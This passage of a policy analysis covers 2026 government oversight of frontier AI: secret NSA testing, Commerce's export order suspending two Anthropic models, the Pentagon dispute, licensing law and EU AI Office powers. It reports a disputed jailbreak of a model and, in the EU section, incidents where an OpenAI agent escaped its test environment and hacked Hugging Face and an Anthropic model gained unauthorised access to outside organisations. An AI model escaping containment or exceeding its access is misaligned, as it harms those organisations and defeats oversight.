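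Six days after Trump signed the order, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath warned that the government could use this power to reward its friends. His Just Security article, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, borrows the term "chokepoint" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use it for a point in a network, such as a payment system, that a state can close to others. Heath argues that the order could create one for AI. The NSA can designate a model by a secret procedure, and the government and the developer can then limit it to partners they choose for as long as they like. Large developers might welcome this, because they help write the rules and the government's approval makes them look responsible. Smaller companies would have to seek favour, and one law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

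Events since June support only part of this argument. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, and companies have released other powerful models since then, so the indefinite control that Heath thought possible has not become the norm. Anthropic's experience also shows that a leading developer can be a target as easily as an ally. But a government can reward or punish companies without indefinite control, since even a short delay can hurt a company in a market where new models appear every few weeks.

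The Center for American Progress says the administration could, for example, secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened. If it had, neither the Democrats nor a court would have an obvious way to find out.

### How much has to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. Leaked results could guide attackers, and developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA also has classified knowledge of attacks and defences that CAISI could not easily reproduce. Even the list of partners could show an attacker which companies hold a model worth stealing and which hospitals have had no early chance to repair their systems.

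Classified work can still leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target, and the NSA has lost its own hacking tools before. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because fewer experts can check the tests.

The same reasons do not justify hiding the procedure, because publishing it would not tell an attacker how to break into anything. De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before its release and keep some details secret. She points out that export-control rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A rule for AI could likewise list the kinds of hacking ability that lead to review, set a maximum length for the review, and let the developer release the model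 if the government misses the deadline. She also wants written reasons and an appeal to another authority.

More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked Trump in September to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also affects competition, because only the big companies have read the rules. If those companies can know the rules, it's hard to see why smaller American developers can't. Foreign governments have an interest too, because the framework may prevent companies from sharing models with them. Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* whether it does, and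 the White House's request about British testers had made the issue urgent.

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would let outsiders check the tests without making the tests public. Federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, would assess the evaluation standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but several, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, depend on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. They would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from the department that funds them.

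### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

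The auditors will examine the companies, not the government. They could still help a developer in a dispute with the government, because an official who exaggerated a model's dangers to delay its launch might have to explain why an independent auditor had found something different. But an auditor chosen and paid by a company may be reluctant to contradict either its client or the White House, and no reported term of the accord gives auditors access to the NSA's tests or logs.

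### Whether this is mission creep

The president openly announced that the hacking tests would move to the NSA, and he had good reason for this change of mission. Models had become much better at finding flaws in software, and CAISI's agreements already allowed for some classified testing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had set up the basic structure of a workable system and regretted only that it was not compulsory.

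The government's control over releases has gone further than the order's text. The order let officials help choose early users and disclaimed any power of preclearance, yet within six weeks the government had asked OpenAI to limit a launch and then reportedly approved the wider one. OpenAI agreed to the limit, but it did so two weeks after the export-control order had shown what could happen to a developer the government wanted to restrain. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the result as a de facto involuntary licensing system. This is mission creep, because a programme for testing models has become a means of deciding when companies may sell them.

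It is harder to tell whether the government has misused the models themselves. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA therefore assesses models that its own staff may want to use. No public evidence shows that it has used a submitted model or test results in its own operations. But the order never states a purpose for the access, so such use might not count as a breach. The agencies could fix this by publishing a rule that officials may use a submitted model only to assess its risks and help repair the flaws it finds, unless the developer agrees otherwise in a separate contract. Someone outside the NSA would need to see the logs to check that officials were following the rule.

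## The order that shut down two Anthropic models, and the limits proposed since

Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any power to license AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two Anthropic models off the market.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was the public version and had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that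 Commerce had sent the letter.

The order also affected American allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that security specialists in partner countries were shut out.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

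On 26 June OpenAI also began a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and told them which partners would have access. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

### Whether using a model is an export

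Commerce sent its letter confidentially, but Bloomberg published it four days later. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter binds the recipient at once, whereas a general rule can take months of drafting and public comment. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

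The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled technology to an Indian colleague in the same office, the rule treats this as an export to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. The rule applies only if the engineer "releases" technology or source code.

Anthropic probably does not release anything of the kind to an ordinary user, who sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several points in BIS's rules that count against the department. In 2016 BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not one either. It has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House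 of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export control, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

The department's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories could use distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. On this view, letting a foreign laboratory query a model gives it the technology, only more slowly. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every chat with Fable a controlled release when the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code one.

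Rozenshtein also suggests a theory that some answers could themselves be controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Commerce restricted the models as a whole. To defend a total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

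The case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights is much stronger, because the weights are the technology itself. But barring those employees could have kept the company's researchers from repairing the flaw that worried the government.

Commerce also chose an odd regulation to cite. It concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, and the department did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared. As Commerce applied it, a Canadian dentist who used Fable to draft letters needed the same licence as a Russian military agency. Commerce cited a second provision, which allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This fits the subject better but does not settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

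A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted it a week later, so the government could use the same legal theory again without a court having approved it. Developers have fewer ways to challenge an export order than most other agency decisions, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to sue federal agencies. Developers can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency had no power to issue it.

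### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who had left his job as the White House's AI adviser in March, gave the fullest account of the government's side. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

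Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

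When Anthropic launched Fable, it predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and it planned to catch attackers by monitoring use and keeping customer data for 30 days. Before the release, American officials, AISI and private testers had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if any narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

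The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic calls it "narrow", but a method that works only on software flaws could still do great harm if an attacker used it to find a new one in a hospital network. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is the better argument, because withdrawing Fable would achieve little if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. An independent tester could have checked this in days by giving both models the same code. However, Sacks says Anthropic refused an earlier request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company's statement doesn't mention one. If he is right, the government had a better reason to use a legal order.

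Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had greatly alarmed officials, and saw the order as part of a long feud with the company. The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and the administration's allies denied a connection. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later also suggests that officials were worried about hacking ability in general.

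### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The dispute began over a contract under which American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

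Hegseth met the company's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These facts are undisputed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

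Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation. It sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts have since reached opposite results.

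In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under the first statute. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic had challenged. The government had feared that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude on military systems, but Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

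On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

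Anthropic therefore still has one of the two labels. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The government's appeal in the California case was also open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the Washington case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

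Thayer (2026) makes the case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which were only contract terms.

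The government has not always acted as if it feared sabotage. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos to hack foreign adversaries. If the reports are accurate, the company is cooperating, so they are not evidence that the agency misused a model submitted for testing.

The Washington ruling worries other contractors. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

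### Where the leverage came from

Being able to evaluate Anthropic's models seems to have given the government little of its power over the company. A commercial partner reportedly demonstrated the jailbreak, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted before the new classified testing process could have started. Officials had tested Fable's safeguards before its release, but if Anthropic's account is right, their results would have helped the company's case. The government's power came from military purchasing in February and export law in June, and it would have had both even if no public body had ever tested a model.

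Officials' access to company plans mattered more in OpenAI's case. OpenAI showed them its plans for GPT-5.6, which gave them the chance to ask for a restricted launch before the public had the model. The Center for American Progress calls the order against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later model, but no published evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI.

Limits that apply only to testing bodies would therefore not have protected Anthropic. Even if CAISI had kept every transcript secret and used each one only to assess risk, Commerce could still have sent its letter. Limits also have to apply to the officials who can block a sale or cancel a contract, wherever they get their information.

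There is still a good reason to separate CAISI from BIS. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so a developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards may worry that the worst transcript will become the basis for the next export order. A tester who finds a real emergency should be able to report it, so rather than ban all sharing between the two, Congress could require a written referral that identifies the danger and the evidence, with a copy for the developer.

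### The argument about "de facto licensing"

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the president exercising such power in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. An administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president had invested went ahead.

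Commentators on the right and in the press gave similar accounts. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for a release. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

The argument's weak point is that a developer can still, in principle, refuse. "Licensing" describes June and early July well, but there is less evidence that the government has approved every major release since. The Brennan Center still expects developers to be cautious, because one that launches over the government's objections could face legal and financial retaliation.

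An informal system gives a company less recourse than a formal one. A company that has "voluntarily" agreed to delay a launch has no refusal to appeal against, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, demand a decision and appeal if refused.

### Telling an emergency from coercion

Officials sometimes have to act before they can explain themselves. If someone discovered on a Friday evening that a public model would take over hospital networks on request, few people would want the government to wait for a hearing on Monday. Four questions can help distinguish a genuine emergency order from a pretext. Did officials apply a standard they had already published? Did they show the company their evidence? Did they treat comparable models alike? Could the company appeal promptly to someone independent?

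The June order did badly on the first two. Commerce had published no threshold for deciding when a model is dangerous. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that it received only verbal evidence, although Sacks's account implies that the company already knew what officials wanted fixed.

The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. The government also restricted OpenAI's next model, though by request and before its release, but it apparently did not restrict GPT-5.5, the model Anthropic said could find the same flaws. There was also no prompt appeal. The order lasted 18 days, which is a long time for a company to go without its newest product but short compared with a lawsuit.

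Failing these tests leaves outsiders unable to rule out that officials acted in bad faith, though it does not prove that they did. A real emergency could excuse the lack of a published standard the first time, and perhaps a day or two's delay in producing evidence, but not more than two weeks of silence.

Hegseth's ultimatum in February looks more like coercion than the June order does. He named the contract terms he wanted and threatened two contradictory punishments if he did not get them. In June the government asked for a safety flaw to be fixed, which is the kind of request a power over dangerous technology is meant for. The courts may still decide that the February designation was lawful, in which case it would not be coercion in the sense used here. But even in the Washington ruling, the court did not explain how one company could be both a threat to the supply chain and a supplier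 the country could not do without.

### What speech law requires of a licence

American courts have long dealt with laws that require an official's approval before something can reach the public. In the early 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set out what a film licensing system must include.

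- The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court, and must prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the existing situation.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Other rulings require narrow, objective and definite standards, so that an official cannot refuse permission out of dislike for the applicant. The Supreme Court later relaxed some of the *Freedman* rules for ordinary business licences. *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004) concerned a town's licences for adult businesses. The Court accepted ordinary court procedures there because the licensing criteria were simple and did not depend on the content of what the shops sold.

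Under the *Freedman* rules, Commerce, rather than Anthropic, would have had to go to court over the June order. It would have had to ask a judge within days to confirm the restriction and present evidence about the jailbreak. If it did nothing, Anthropic could have restored the models. A test for "advanced cyber capabilities" leaves officials more room for judgement than a town's zoning rules do, which is a reason to prefer the stricter version.

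It is uncertain whether the First Amendment applies to models. The closest precedent involves export controls on encryption software. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his source code, partly because the rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding.

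Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but a model's billions of weights are not written for readers. The government could argue that it is regulating what a model does, not what anyone expresses with it. Legion Legaltech argued the opposite in its lawsuit, claiming that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

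In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This seems right, because in either case an official with broad discretion can hold up something valuable until its owner gives in. Constitutional law is clearer when the government punishes a company for what it says, since *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) bars officials from using regulatory threats to suppress speech.

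### Limits that Congress could set

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would apply whichever law the president used. The government has already acted against one company under export law and two procurement statutes, so limiting only one of these laws would leave officials free to use the others.

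Judicial review works best if the statute puts the burden of proof on the government, since judges may otherwise defer to it. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply-chain designation in April, it weighed the military's needs during a war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", a comparison almost any company would lose. The statute could require the government to show a judge, in private if necessary, that the model gives attackers substantially more help than models already on the market do.

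A time limit makes an order lapse unless officials take a further step. The limit should also restrict renewals, or the government could reissue the same 14-day order every two weeks. Disclosure would help outsiders check an order's legal basis. Most of the criticism of Commerce's reasoning was possible only because Bloomberg obtained the letter. Commerce could have published the letter and kept the details of the jailbreak secret.

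Congress would have difficulty overriding a president's restriction on a model. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. A president who had just restricted a model would presumably veto the bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A better limit would be for each restriction to expire unless Congress votes to extend it.

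Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should have a formal power to "block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An independent assessment would have helped in June, when the dispute depended on a technical comparison that neither side could settle by assertion. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training.

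Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a more cautious draft bill in Congress. Politico published the draft in October. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This comes close to the *Freedman* model, because the government must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite wording it called "not precise enough".

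The Center for American Progress describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. An emergency power to shut down models would need limits, or it would only make another order like June's easier to defend in court.

Congress has also considered a narrower measure. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the following year's defence bill included language that would stop the department from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. This would directly address the February dispute but would not affect export controls. Officials could also try to evade it by giving another reason, as they did in California when they cited a loss of trust.

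### Objections to these limits

The proposed limits may be too weak against a government determined to punish a company. Anthropic won in one court but still carries the label at issue in the other, and even a company that won both cases could lose its next contract for unwritten reasons. Fear of this may keep developers from suing. Letting customers challenge an order would help, as Legion Legaltech's lawsuit suggests, because customers have less to lose from angering the government.

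The proposed limits may also be too strong. A requirement to prove imminent catastrophe could stop officials from acting on good but incomplete evidence, especially if only a few people have seen a dangerous jailbreak work. It would also exclude serious harms that fall short of catastrophe, such as a model that makes it easy to rob small banks. A lower standard for restrictions of a few days, and a higher one for longer restrictions, would solve much of this problem.

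Courts can be too slow for either side. Lin issued a preliminary order within 17 days of Anthropic's lawsuit, but her final judgment took more than five months, and in that time a frontier model can go from the best available to second-rate. Delay also hurts the government if a judge needs weeks to understand a jailbreak that criminals are already using. Congress could set deadlines and assign these cases to judges with security clearances and technical advisers.

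Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large developers can afford lawyers, security clearances and outside assessments more easily than small competitors can, so rules they helped write may protect them from competition as well as from the government. But the secret framework already favours the largest companies. Published criteria and free government testing for small developers would reduce that advantage.

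Open-weight models are the hardest case for all of these proposals. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and restore it three weeks later because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, so an effective order has to come before publication. At that point, there is the least evidence of harm and the strongest argument that the government is restraining speech.

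## The European AI Office: compulsory access with duties of secrecy

The AI Office can order a company to hand over information or give it access to a model, whereas AISI depends on developers' consent. A company that refuses the Office risks a large fine. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which takes the most serious decisions, including fines, in its own name.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The European Parliament and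 Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these powers in place. It also put the Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### What the Office can demand

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus any further information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

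The Office can also test a model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

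In July 2026 the European Commission clarified what that phrase covers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may include everything the developer's own employees can reach, but it must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in its decision. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

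If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the matter on that basis, as Christoph (2026) described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must have evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer might challenge this provision because Articles 91, 92 and 101 do not mention interim orders and an implementing regulation may only fill in the details of the act it implements. The Commission could reply that Article 93, on corrective measures, already lets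 it restrict a model.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same ceiling applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's main rules, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. Christoph estimates that 3% would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion.

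The Office receives much of its information without having to demand it. Most of the leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories send the Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on the risks of each new model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code relies on the Act's confidentiality rules.

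The code also asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term Charnock and colleagues criticise as undefined in practice. They propose three levels of access. Evaluators of a minor update might only send prompts and receive little background information. Evaluators of a model with a large jump in abilities would see some of its internal workings, and those testing the biggest advances would get full access, including fine-tuning. These terms cover evaluators whom the developer invites. When the Office tests a model, the much longer list in the July regulation applies.

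### How it has used its powers

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office soon used those powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

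Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described some of the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the developers that received the safety questions.

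In October the Office turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office had found them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

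None of these accounts describes a compulsory evaluation or a fine, so the Office seems to have used only the mildest of its powers. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The law gives the Commission this power and sets out when it can use it, though a company may still find the statement threatening.

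### What the Office owes in return

The Act's main protection for developers is Article 78, which applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must secure it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

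The duty to protect trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Britain's Official Secrets Act has no exception for either.

Article 78 sets fairly loose limits on sharing confidential information. An authority must consult the source before disclosing information that national authorities have exchanged with each other or with the Commission, but only if the information concerns certain systems used by police, border or asylum authorities and disclosure would endanger security. A separate paragraph preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings. Another lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with them that guarantees adequate secrecy.

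Article 78 also does not state, as the EU's main competition regulation does, that the Commission may use information from an investigation only for the purpose for which it acquired it. The deletion duty implies a similar limit, but it covers how long officials keep the data, not how they use it in the meantime. A developer could still rely on *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), in which the Court of Justice said that such a limit protects companies' rights of defence, though the judgment also allows the Commission to open a new inquiry into something it finds by chance.

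The July amendment more clearly limits what the Commission may use information for in one case, when an AI system is built into a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission then needs the company's agreement to use what it learned under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, or the reverse. The rule appears in a recital, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret a law.

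Officials also have a personal duty of secrecy. Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty forbids them to disclose professional secrets, especially information about companies, even after they leave. The EU's staff rules repeat the ban, and an official who breaks it can lose their job.

Outside experts who test a model for the Commission must accept the same treaty duty and maintain their own security procedures, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with a developer in the previous 12 months, though a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. A developer can object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for dismissing the expert only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

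### One set of biological-risk results

Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The Office already has the scores from the developer's report. It now wants the transcripts, to see whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to help. Some of the transcripts contain correct answers that a terrorist could use.

The officials working on the case would read the transcripts first. The duties in Article 78 apply to the Commission as a whole, so the article does not confine the transcripts to that team or require a list of readers. If the Office decided to run its own tests on the model, it could also show the transcripts to the experts it appointed.

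The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office and can alert it to systemic risks, could also ask for them. The panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), limit its access to what is necessary and proportionate for a particular task, with due regard for trade secrets.

Article 78 does not entitle a national health agency to the transcripts. The Commission could still warn the agency about the danger, but would have to decide how much detail the warning needed. A prosecutor might get the transcripts from the developer under national criminal law, which Article 78 does not affect. AISI would have a weaker claim, because the paragraph on sharing information with other countries refers to "regulatory authorities", and the British government has said that AISI is not a regulator.

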